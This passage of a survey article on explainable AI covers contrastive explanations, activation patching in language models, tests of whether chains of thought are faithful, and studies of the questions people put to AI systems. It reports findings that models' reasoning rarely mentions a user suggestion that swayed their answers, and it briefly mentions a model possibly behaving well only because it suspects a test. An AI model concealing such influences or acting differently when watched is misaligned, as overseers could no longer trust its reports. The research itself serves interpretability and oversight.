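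In this basic form, the theorem addresses why a model gave one output rather than any other. That is enough for a lender with two outputs. With more outputs, the change may lead to the wrong foil. If the question is why the model chose "crow" rather than "magpie", for example, the change may produce "emu". Treating "magpie" and "not magpie" as the only two outputs fixes this, but the theorem then links the changes to sets that guarantee only "not magpie", which is weaker than guaranteeing "crow". Geibinger and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the foil as an input.

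### What a chosen baseline leaves open

Someone has to supply the foil for all of these methods. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes it "more or less for granted" that people who ask for an explanation have another outcome in mind, and calls the reference cases the "trickiest component". Even when the foil is known, someone still has to choose the reference cases. If an applicant wants to know why the bank didn't approve the loan, the baseline could be every approved applicant, the hundred most similar ones, or one approved relative, and for most models these baselines would give different importance scores.

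Grouping foils helps when there are too many to examine one by one. Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of foils by which prompt words separated them from GPT-2's choice. When that choice was "he", one group included "she", "her" and "herself". But someone still has to choose which group they care about.

A score measured against a foil also doesn't show what change would be enough. The refused applicant gets −1/2 for income and −1/2 for debts whether the baseline is someone with an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000 or a millionaire with no debts. CF-SHAP's arrows would show that income should go up and debts down, but not how far. CounterShapley does provide target figures, but they come from the counterfactual it started with. The applicant can learn that 40,000 and 10,000 would be enough only if someone runs the model on those figures.

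## The case for testing language models by intervention

Entering new figures and running the lender's model again is an intervention, meaning that somebody sets a value by hand and observes what follows. Researchers do the same inside language models. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers, called internal values, that later layers use. Anyone with access to the model can record these values and look for patterns in them, but many researchers think the only good evidence about what a value does comes from changing it.

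### Information that a model has but does not use

One common way of looking for patterns is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some fact from the internal values, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A probe can succeed even if the model makes no use of the information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes this easy to see. It takes a number *x* and computes three internal values, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is

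$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

A probe could read *x* perfectly from *h*₁, but *h*₁ has a weight of zero, so changing it never affects the output. In this example, the zero weight is visible in the formula. In a model with billions of weights, the practical way to find out whether a value affects the output is to change it and run the rest of the network.

Joshi and colleagues think interpretability papers often blur this difference. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They blame ambiguous verbs such as "encodes" rather than unreliable experiments.

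Their remedy is to say which rung of Pearl's ladder of causation each claim is on. They illustrate the three rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests, though some users get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks it into complying:

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain internal values go together with refusals? | One can predict refusals from this layer |
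| Intervention | If a researcher replaces these values, does the rate of refusals change? | Changing this layer changes refusals under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the values would have led to a refusal? | This change would have led to a refusal on this prompt |

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Suppose a probe accurately predicts refusals from the values in a certain layer. Those values may cause the refusals, or an earlier layer may affect both. Replacing the values can distinguish these cases, but it doesn't show that this layer is the only mechanism of refusal, because others might have the same effect. Nor does it show that the change would stop jailbreaks nobody has tried yet.

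### Activation patching, step by step

A researcher who wants to replace internal values has to choose what to replace them with. Setting them to zero is simple but crude. The values that a model computes for "The Colosseum is in" carry many pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English and that it is about a place, and zeroing them removes everything at once. Activation patching replaces them with values from a second prompt that differs in only one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

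1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal values. The answer should be "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The answer should be "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the values of one part of the network with those saved in step 1.
4. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat with other parts.

The first prompt is called "clean" and the second "corrupted". If the output changes to "Paris", the overwritten part matters for the answer.

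The experiment traces only what differs between the two prompts. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), swapping the landmark finds parts that deal with landmarks, while pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation finds where the model stores the language. Neither pair would reveal a part that does the same thing on both prompts, however important it is.

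Copying clean values into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying corrupted values into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the clean values were necessary for that answer.

The strict lender shows why noising and denoising can give different results. The clean case is an approved applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000, and the corrupted case is the refused applicant. Copying only the approved income or only the approved debts into the refused application doesn't change the decision, so denoising one feature at a time finds neither. But copying either of the refused applicant's figures into the approved application leads to a refusal, so noising finds both. With the more lenient lender, which refuses only people with both problems, denoising finds both features and noising one at a time finds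 neither. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real language models contain both arrangements, since some parts depend on one another and others can each do the same job alone.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than one might expect. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early part of the model copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's value brings back "Prize", but only because that value already depends on the earlier copying.

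### Why researchers measure a logit difference

The effect of a patch is usually a matter of degree, so researchers need a measure. The most common one is again the logit difference, here between "Paris" and "Rome". With LD for this gap, Zhang and Nanda compute

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

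An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If the gap is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

Like Yin and Neubig's gradient scores, this measure compares the right answer with a foil. A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The measure is the score of "Mary" minus the score of the foil, "John". If a part of the model raises the scores of all names equally because a name fits here, it makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't change the difference.

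Probabilities have two further drawbacks. Adding 2 to a word's raw score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Probabilities can also hide parts of the model that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two known attention heads (components that move information between words) that push against the correct name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the probability of that name on the corrupted prompt was already down to 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Measuring probability therefore revealed only one of the two heads, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

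The corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can bring the two answers' scores closer together and look like a partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's score separately.

### How patching can mislead

The result can depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. An influential earlier study added random noise to the numbers representing the landmark, instead of swapping it for another, and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with noise, they saw a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was much weaker when they swapped landmarks. Across different versions of the experiment, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

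Adding noise may disrupt the model's normal workings as well as remove information. In the John and Mary sentences, certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the answer from earlier in the sentence, and they normally give Mary 58% of their attention. Swapping the names reverses the roles but keeps this pattern. With noise, the heads give 26% of their attention to Mary and 21% to John, a split that doesn't occur on ordinary sentences of this kind. Swapping is therefore the better choice wherever a suitable second prompt exists.

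The choice of words to swap also affects which heads a technique finds. Changing only the second "John" revealed at most one of the three heads that copy the answer, while changing the two names at the start revealed all three with almost every technique.

Disabling a head that contributes a lot in normal use can also make it look fairly unimportant, because some heads that otherwise do little compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

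Makelov and colleagues discovered a pitfall that is harder to foresee. Researchers often want to patch just a single direction instead of a whole component. A direction is a weighted combination of internal values that may represent one concept. In the tiny network above, an input of 1 gives the internal values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying *h*₃ from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, because *h*₃ carries the number to the output.

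Now copy the average of *h*₁ and *h*₂ instead. It is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each of them and the internal values become (3, 2, 1). The output is

$$0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5.$$

This patch looks just as successful, but *h*₃ still has its old value of 1. The runs differed in *h*₁, which has no effect on the output, and the patch used this difference to switch on *h*₂, which is zero in every normal run. The patch created a new route to the output, so we learn nothing from it about the route the network uses.

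Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 Small. They searched one component for the direction that best controlled whether the model preferred Mary or John. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole component increased it by 8%. A large effect from part of a component is suspicious when the whole component lacks it. They then removed the portion of the direction that can't affect later layers. This should have made little difference if the direction were genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5%.

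A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, passed the same check. Patching it reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and by 127.5% after the removal. Patching a single direction can therefore work, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that it has.

### Can anyone verify a counterfactual about a network?

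Anyone who has a network's weights can run it again on the same prompt and change one internal value during the run, although nobody can replay an applicant's life with a higher salary. It is therefore puzzling that Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about a model's internals "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

Take their own definition of a necessary component. For a prompt *x*₀ and a component *S* with internal values *h*ₛ, the claim is that

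$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

or in words, that the output on this prompt would have been different if the component's values had been zero. Checking this takes two runs. Joshi and colleagues object that the claim needs a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. But the network can serve as that model. All earlier values stay as they were, and the network recomputes all later ones. They also point out that patching experiments usually report an average over many prompts, which says little about any single prompt. That is true, but a researcher can simply report the result for each prompt.

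The claim seems too pessimistic when the prompt, the values and the change are all stated exactly. The randomness in a model's choice of words need not matter either, if one compares the model's scores for possible words before it picks one.

The claim is more convincing when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognized that a request was harmful. Running this experiment requires knowing which internal values amount to recognizing harm, and the illusion in GPT-2 shows that a successful patch isn't enough to identify them. Several descriptions of a network's internals can fit the same set of experiments, and Joshi and colleagues are right that more reruns of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

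If a researcher disables a head and a spare head takes over, the output may stay the same. The researcher can let the spare react or hold it at its original value, and the disabled head may turn out to be necessary only in the second experiment. Both results are correct, but they answer different counterfactual questions. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when activation patching amounts to a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

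### A suggestion that models rarely mention

Intervention is most useful when a model's account of its reasoning leaves something out. Many language models now write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before the final answer. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two such models descriptions of real ethical disputes and asked whether the writer of each one was in the wrong. They treated an online community's verdict as the correct answer. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong but were curious what the model thought.

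| Model | Accuracy without the suggestion | Accuracy with it | Responses that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 62.5% | at least 113 of 500 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 76.2% | 72.6% | at least 4 of 500 |

The counts are minimums because Im and colleagues checked by hand only the responses that matched keywords such as "suggested". The other 387 DeepSeek responses did not all conceal an influence, since the suggestion made no difference to many of the answers. But someone who read only Gemma's reasoning would hardly ever learn that there had been a suggestion.

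To find out where the suggestion acted, the researchers took a finished response and fed it to the model twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the model's predictions for each next word came from the suggestion. They then trained a small extra network to edit the internal values at a middle layer so that the predictions after one prompt matched those after the other.

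This produced a separate edit for every token, the unit of text a model reads, such as a word, a comma or a line break. Im and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score how much each edit contributed to the match, with no edits as the baseline. The highest scores were mostly on tokens that few people would think to examine. For Gemma, the most frequent was a four-space indent. Others were line breaks, punctuation and words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author".

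These scores describe the edits and only suggest where to look in the original model. The researchers therefore removed the edits one at a time and found that removing those with higher scores tended to have larger effects (the typical rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek). They then used activation patching on the original model, without the extra network. Patching the question and the filler tokens together removed 16.2% of the difference between the two sets of predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. This was between 2.3 and 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens.

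Im and colleagues call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. The comparison with random tokens shows that they found a real location, but more than four fifths of the influence is still unexplained. The experiment also shows how the two approaches can work together. An importance method narrowed thousands of tokens to a few candidates, which would have been slow to do by patching alone, and the interventions tested whether those candidates mattered.

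### Testing the explanations that models write

A chain of thought is an explanation, and so is the text a model generates when a user asks it to justify an answer. Researchers can test these explanations without looking inside the model. When an explanation gives a reason for an answer, it implies something about how the model would answer if that reason were absent. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related or changed inputs. It is a form of simulation accuracy, and the observer can be a person, as in Yin and Neubig's study, or another language model.

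Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used it to compare importance scores with explanations that models write themselves. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted what each model would answer to a different question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The researchers turned the importance scores, an approximation of Shapley values, into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the change in the percentage of predictions that were exactly right:

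| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The chain of thought scored highest as an explanation and the most important sentence second, partly because both gave the judge content from the passage, which its instructions did not include. That content helps with any question about the passage, whichever model is answering. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's chain of thought while it predicted another model's answers. Llama's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by 18.2 on average for the other two models, so perhaps three quarters of the gain had little to do with how Llama in particular works. The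 result for sentences is somewhat more reassuring, because a random sentence from the passage improved predictions for Llama by only 4.5 points, against 16.9 for the top-ranked one.

The test is more demanding if the second input is a real alteration of the first. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict the answer they would give without the cue. The training rewarded a model for reporting that a cue had changed its answer and for not attributing its answer to a cue that had made no difference. It did not discourage the model from following the cue.

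On a measure that balances these two goals, the training improved predictions by 35 points. The improvement was only 2 points when the altered input was an ordinary variation, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. The training seems mostly to have taught the models to report one kind of influence, which is still useful to a developer who is worried about that kind.

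### Training models to predict interventions on themselves

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* has a more direct approach, which is to use the results of interventions as the training material. In one task, the researchers ran many activation patching experiments on a model, Qwen3-8B, with pairs like the Paris and Rome prompts. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether each patch would change the answer, and to what. In another task, the copy had to predict what would happen to its answer to a multiple-choice question if someone deleted a hint such as "Hint: B". The percentages of completely correct predictions were:

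| Who predicts | Patching | Deleting the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen said the hint had made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, when the true figure was about half. With training, it predicted its own behaviour better than Llama could predict Qwen's from the same data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* attributes this partly to privileged access, meaning a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Even so, the paper says people should check such explanations by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

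*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that occurred naturally in conversations with users. Gemma-3-27B, for example, said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. A second AI model investigated such cases by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

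Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits like this one. The training worked and carried over to new kinds of conversation and to planted hints. But after training on data about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the models swapped. One difference between the studies is that the patching task gave the predictor some of Qwen's internal values, which may be easier for Qwen to interpret than for Llama. That can't explain the result for deleted hints, where both models saw only text. Privileged access may help with a simple, repeated kind of influence but not with the varied causes of natural behaviour, though neither study tested this.

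The same cases were also used to test tools that read a model's internal values without changing them. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that describe internal values in words or answer questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions, and they did not help predictors from OpenAI or Google either. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. However, in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour did one of the tools state that this part of the prompt caused it.

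This fits the argument that reading is a poor substitute for intervening, but the comparison isn't fair. Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude activation patching, which comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess. They also acknowledge that nobody needs a prediction when they can make the edit and rerun the model, which costs one or two dollars for a whole investigation. The tools are meant for cases where no such edit is available. For instance, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. No one knows how to edit a prompt to remove that suspicion and leave everything else the same.

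## What people ask when they question a model

Miller's claim that people want contrastive explanations came from research on everyday explanation. Several groups of researchers have since collected and classified the questions people ask AI systems. How they classified them matters a great deal, because most people who ask "why?" don't say "rather than what".

### A chatbot about the Titanic

Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a chatbot that told people their chances of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. The predictions came from a model made of many decision trees. People could describe themselves or play one of two ready-made passengers, and could then type anything they liked. Kuźba and Biecek analysed 621 conversations from a two-week period and counted how many contained each type of question at least once:

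| Type of question | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Why | "why is my chance so low?" | 73 |
| What if | "what if I'm older?" | 72 |
| What the bot knows about the user | "what do you know about me" | 57 |
| The data | "how many women survived" | 54 |
| Feature importance | "Does gender influence the survival chance?" | 31 |
| How to improve | "what should I do to survive" | 24 |
| Comparing groups | "are men more likely to die than women" | 22 |
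| Who does best | "who is most likely to survive" | 20 |
| The model itself | questions about its accuracy or code | 14 |
| Why two passengers' predictions differ | no example given | 1 |

These counts add up to 368, so at least 253 conversations contained none of these questions. Among the people who did ask, what-if questions were more than twice as common as questions about feature importance. The bot could answer both, with a different plot for each, and the only question it suggested was "what do you know about me". The what-if count probably understates interest in such questions, since some users entered another passenger's details and compared the predictions themselves.

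But these users were not typical. Most came from the data science community, and some may have seen a demonstration of what the bot could do. They also had nothing at stake, so they were perhaps more likely to change their age to see what happens than someone who had been refused a loan.

The single question in the last row doesn't count against the contrastive view, because Kuźba and Biecek used the label "contrastive" only for questions about why two passengers got different predictions. They filed "why is my chance so low?" under "why", although the person asking it presumably expected a higher chance. They put "how was this calculated?", which has no obvious foil, in the same category. The 73 conversations could therefore contain many contrastive questions or very few.

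### Nine in ten questions, or three in ten

A broader definition gives a very different result. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, studied planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They showed 15 people three short animations of plans: a family crossing a river, parcels travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions, six what-questions and five how-questions. Krarup and colleagues classed 151 (89.9%) as contrastive questions about the plan.

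However, their coding gave every why-question a foil. They split each question into a fact and a "sometimes implied" alternative, and if the participant had mentioned no alternative, they took it to be the opposite of the fact. They even counted the six why-questions they set aside as off topic, such as why a pink square had turned green, as contrastive.

In the largest group of questions, 75 in all, participants asked why the plan included some action "rather than not being used". This "rather than not" reading does little to narrow down the answer. Only 35 questions compared the action in the plan with a different one. For instance, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

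In another 17 questions, people asked why the plan left out a certain action. These seem properly contrastive too, since anyone who asks why a plan didn't use the second truck must have thought of using it. Together with the 35, that makes 52 questions, or about three in ten, in which the person named an alternative action. Some of the other 24, which were about the timing or order of actions, might also qualify. Three in ten is a lot when nobody had asked for an alternative, but it is far below nine in ten.

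Krarup and colleagues' statistical test compared the numbers of why-, what- and how-questions, so it shows only that people asked "why" most. The researchers' instructions may have encouraged why-questions, because for the second and third animations they told participants to ask only about the plan's decisions or actions. But participants could ask anything about the first animation, and 65 of their 67 questions were still why-questions. A likelier reason is that the researchers had described each scenario in detail beforehand, which left little else to ask about.

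Miller, who wrote the 2018 survey, also co-wrote a study with a different ranking. In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) analysed 398 explanation dialogues and found that "what" questions were the most common. The findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the "what" category included every question that wasn't a why- or how-question, even those that began with "where", "which" or "is". The dialogues also weren't about a model's outputs. They came from journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court hearings, question sessions on Reddit and conversations with early chatbots. The study defined why-questions as requests for contrastive explanations, so its data can't test whether people who ask why have a foil in mind.

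### What designers hear from users

Designers of commercial AI products often hear what their users want to know. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020; a different Miller) interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM. They started with a list of questions that existing explanation methods could answer and added questions that the interviewees recalled from users. They organized these into the XAI Question Bank, which has nine categories, including the training data, the system's performance, why it gave a certain output, and how to get a different one.

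Liao and colleagues' interviewees often ranked questions about why the system gave a particular output as the most important, and these questions came up for every product. The interviewees said users typically asked why after a surprising result, which fits the contrastive view. But the researchers had put "why" and "why not" on the same card to save time, so the ranking can't show how often users had a particular alternative in mind.

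What-if questions shared a card with questions about how to get a different output, and the card did not rank high. The interviewees mentioned only three user questions of this kind out of 170. On the Titanic chatbot, what-if questions had been as common as why questions. One possible reason for the difference is that commercial products in 2020 rarely offered what-if explanations, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. Another is that the interviewees' reports are second-hand and come from one company, and the designers may have forgotten such questions or never heard them.

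People who ask why a model made a prediction can also need different things. One designer worked on a tool that warned of late deliveries. Its users wanted to know why a delivery would be late so they could decide what to do next: they could do nothing about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. Another designer worked on a tool that predicted sales. LIME could explain that a pair of trousers wouldn't sell because of its boot cut, but the designer wanted to know the effect of a change: "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

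Liao and colleagues also matched types of question to types of explanation. Importance scores for a single output answer "why", while counterfactual explanations answer "why", "why not" and "how to be that". So even if "why" is the most common question, that alone doesn't favour either kind of explanation. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), recommends that designers collect questions from their own product's users before choosing a method. This is good advice because the questions vary so much between settings.

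### Questions that are not about an output

Importance scores, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals all explain a particular output, but people often want to know other things about a system, especially if it could affect them. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Austria who knew little about AI. Half of them, mostly job-seekers and employment counsellors, heard about an algorithm that predicts a job-seeker's chances of finding work. The other half, mostly retired people and carers, heard about a wristband that detects when an older person falls. Each person could question a researcher for half an hour and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

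Participants in a study by Schmude and colleagues asked what the system was for, who would be responsible for it, how counsellors would use it, whether a person could shower with the wristband on, and whether there was a right of appeal. The researchers added questions like these to an existing question bank to make the XAI Novice Question Bank. They counted 69 questions about the system's purpose and context, 89 about its use, 43 about its data and 187 about its technical specifications. The last two counts are inflated because participants received a shortened version of the original question bank after 15 minutes, and most of the data questions and many of the technical ones came only after that. Some participants read questions from the list without understanding them, including one who asked what it meant to say that a system had been "trained".

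Questions about features were an exception, since participants asked most of them before seeing the list. They asked which features the employment algorithm considered, how it weighed a certain feature, and why it included one. Importance scores for the whole model would answer some of these questions, so this is some evidence that ordinary people want to know which features count and how much.

Hardly anyone asked why the system would give one output rather than another, but participants had little reason to, since neither system had made a decision about them that could surprise them. The closest were six questions about how the system would handle a specific case, and several people wanted to know how it would handle their own. These are what-if questions, or close to it.

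Surprise may also explain a result about robots. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos or read reports of robots doing housework. The most common questions were about details of what the robot had done (21.4%), what it was capable of (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. Questions about what the robot would do in hypothetical situations and about how it made sure it was acting correctly had the highest.

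This is surprising because Wachowiak and colleagues had specifically asked for questions that would require the robot to explain itself. But the videos came from publicly available robot demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure such as a broken plate. People have little reason to ask why when a robot simply makes the bed. The high rating for hypothetical situations is harder to attribute to this material, and it suggests that people care about what-ifs even if they don't ask about them most often. However, someone who asks what the robot would do if a child ran into the kitchen wants to predict its behaviour in a new situation, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered what the robot just did.

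An explanation can raise new questions. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave people without AI expertise an importance-based explanation of an image classifier, using LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, and let 40 of them discuss it with a chatbot. Of their 358 questions, 87 were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is, and 168 were about the explanation they had been given, such as what the colours in a SHAP picture meant. The other 103 went beyond the explanation, for example to the limits of the method or what would happen if part of the animal in the image were hidden. More than two thirds of the questions were therefore about understanding the explanation or the terms needed to understand it. The study did not test contrastive or counterfactual explanations, which might have raised just as many questions.

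### Asking a chatbot about its answer

Someone who uses a chatbot can question it about its answer straight away. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered factual questions with two options, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. They saw a language model's answer, sometimes with an explanation or sources, and could write a follow-up question to the model. The researchers classified 200 of these follow-ups, some of them under more than one heading:

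| What the follow-up asked for or expressed | Share |
|---|---|
| More on the same subject | 61.0% |
| Sources, or quotes from them | 19.5% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 5.5% |
| An explanation of how the model got there | 3.5% |
| Doubt or disagreement | 14.5% |

Only seven of the 200 follow-ups asked how the model had arrived at its answer. Another nine, counted here under "more on the same subject", were why-questions about the answer's content. After reading about changes in the size of the human brain, for example, one person asked why it was larger now. That is a question about brains. With a loan model, "why?" almost has to be about the decision, but with a chatbot it is often about the world, and explaining the model's behaviour would miss the point. (Some participants had already seen an explanation, which may have reduced the number who asked for one.)

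The same experiment supports the idea that unmet expectations prompt questions. Participants wrote a follow-up in 33.4% of cases when their own answer matched the model's and in 56.6% when it differed. When they disagreed and the model was wrong, the figure was 67.5%. People who disagreed had an obvious foil, the other of the two options, but most follow-ups didn't ask why the model had rejected it. Participants who doubted the answer tended to say that it couldn't be right or that the sources didn't support it.

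What people ask also depends on what the designer suggests. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an assistant that explained a model's advice on loan applications. Its 61 users sent 1,946 messages, about 40% of them based on five questions the researchers had provided. Many of the rest were similar questions, greetings, or requests for the assistant's own opinion of the application. In a pilot for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a paper about explaining plans, lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range, so the researchers added a tool that suggests questions. The tool probably helps users, but it makes any later count of their questions weaker evidence of what they wanted to know.

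### Working out what the questioner meant

People seldom state the foil, so whoever answers has to infer it. To study how people do this, Besch and Gerstenberg wrote 15 short scenes, three versions of each of five situations. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. For each scene they listed three possible foils. Depending on the situation, these included a different action, a different person acting, and the action not happening.

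They divided 200 people into four groups of about 50. One group chose the foil that the questioner had in mind. The others never saw the why-question and judged the same three alternatives in different ways:

- The second group read the scene without the outcome and chose what could happen next.
- The third learned the outcome and chose the alternative closest to it.
- The fourth learned the outcome and chose what could have happened instead.

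Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the percentages of people who chose each alternative, 45 percentages per group. The first group's choices best matched those of the fourth group, which judged what could have happened instead, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Judgments of what could have happened instead also best predicted individual choices, while judgments of what could happen next predicted them worse than treating all three alternatives as equally likely.

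In one version of the window scene, learning the outcome can change the question people ask. Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works well, and opening the window would do little. Before anything happens, one might expect Frank to act, or someone to turn on the air conditioning. After Sally opens the window, it seems that she wanted to cool the room too, perhaps as a favour to Frank. The natural question is then why she didn't use the air conditioning.

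Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people work out what the questioner finds surprising after the event. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the data, because the fourth group said what *they* thought could have happened, not what a questioner would have expected. The scenes also showed human actions, and participants could assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. Neither is true when someone asks an AI system about an output. A program that explains image classifications might use the classifier's second choice of label as the foil, but the person may never have considered that label.

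In a second experiment, four language models did the same tasks, with 50 answers per scene and task. The table shows how often a model's most frequent choice of foil was also the most popular choice among people. It also shows how much of the variation in foil choices one can predict from judgements, by the same model or by people, of what could have happened instead:

| | Same top choice as people | Variation predicted |
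|---|---|---|
| People | – | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

Guessing among three options would match people in about five scenes, so the two small models did hardly better than chance. The two larger ones did fairly well, although their choices of foil matched their own judgements of what could have happened much less closely than people's choices matched theirs. Current chatbots may well do better, because all four models are well behind the best available in late 2026 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Besch and Gerstenberg's advice that users who ask a chatbot why should also say "rather than what" is still sound, and following it takes only a few words.

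### How far the contrastive claim holds

There is good evidence that unexpected outputs often prompt people to ask why. IBM's designers reported this, and people wrote more follow-ups to a language model when they disagreed with it. In Krarup and colleagues' study, about three in ten questions named an alternative, or foil, without prompting. Besch and Gerstenberg's participants could also pick out a likely foil from the context, although they had to choose from a list. These findings support the weaker claim that people often have a foil in mind.

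The stronger claim, that why-questions about AI are generally contrastive, remains unproven. The 89.9% figure isn't evidence for it, because the coding treated every why-question as having a foil. Why-questions are also only part of what people ask. Depending on the setting, many people would rather know what the system is for, where an answer came from, or what would happen in another case.

A direct test would be fairly simple. When someone asks a system why, researchers could ask what that person had expected instead, and accept "nothing in particular" as an answer. None of these studies did this, and none recorded the questions of people who had just been refused a loan or a job, even though arguments about explanation most often use those people as their example.

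## Whether importance scores can answer what-if questions

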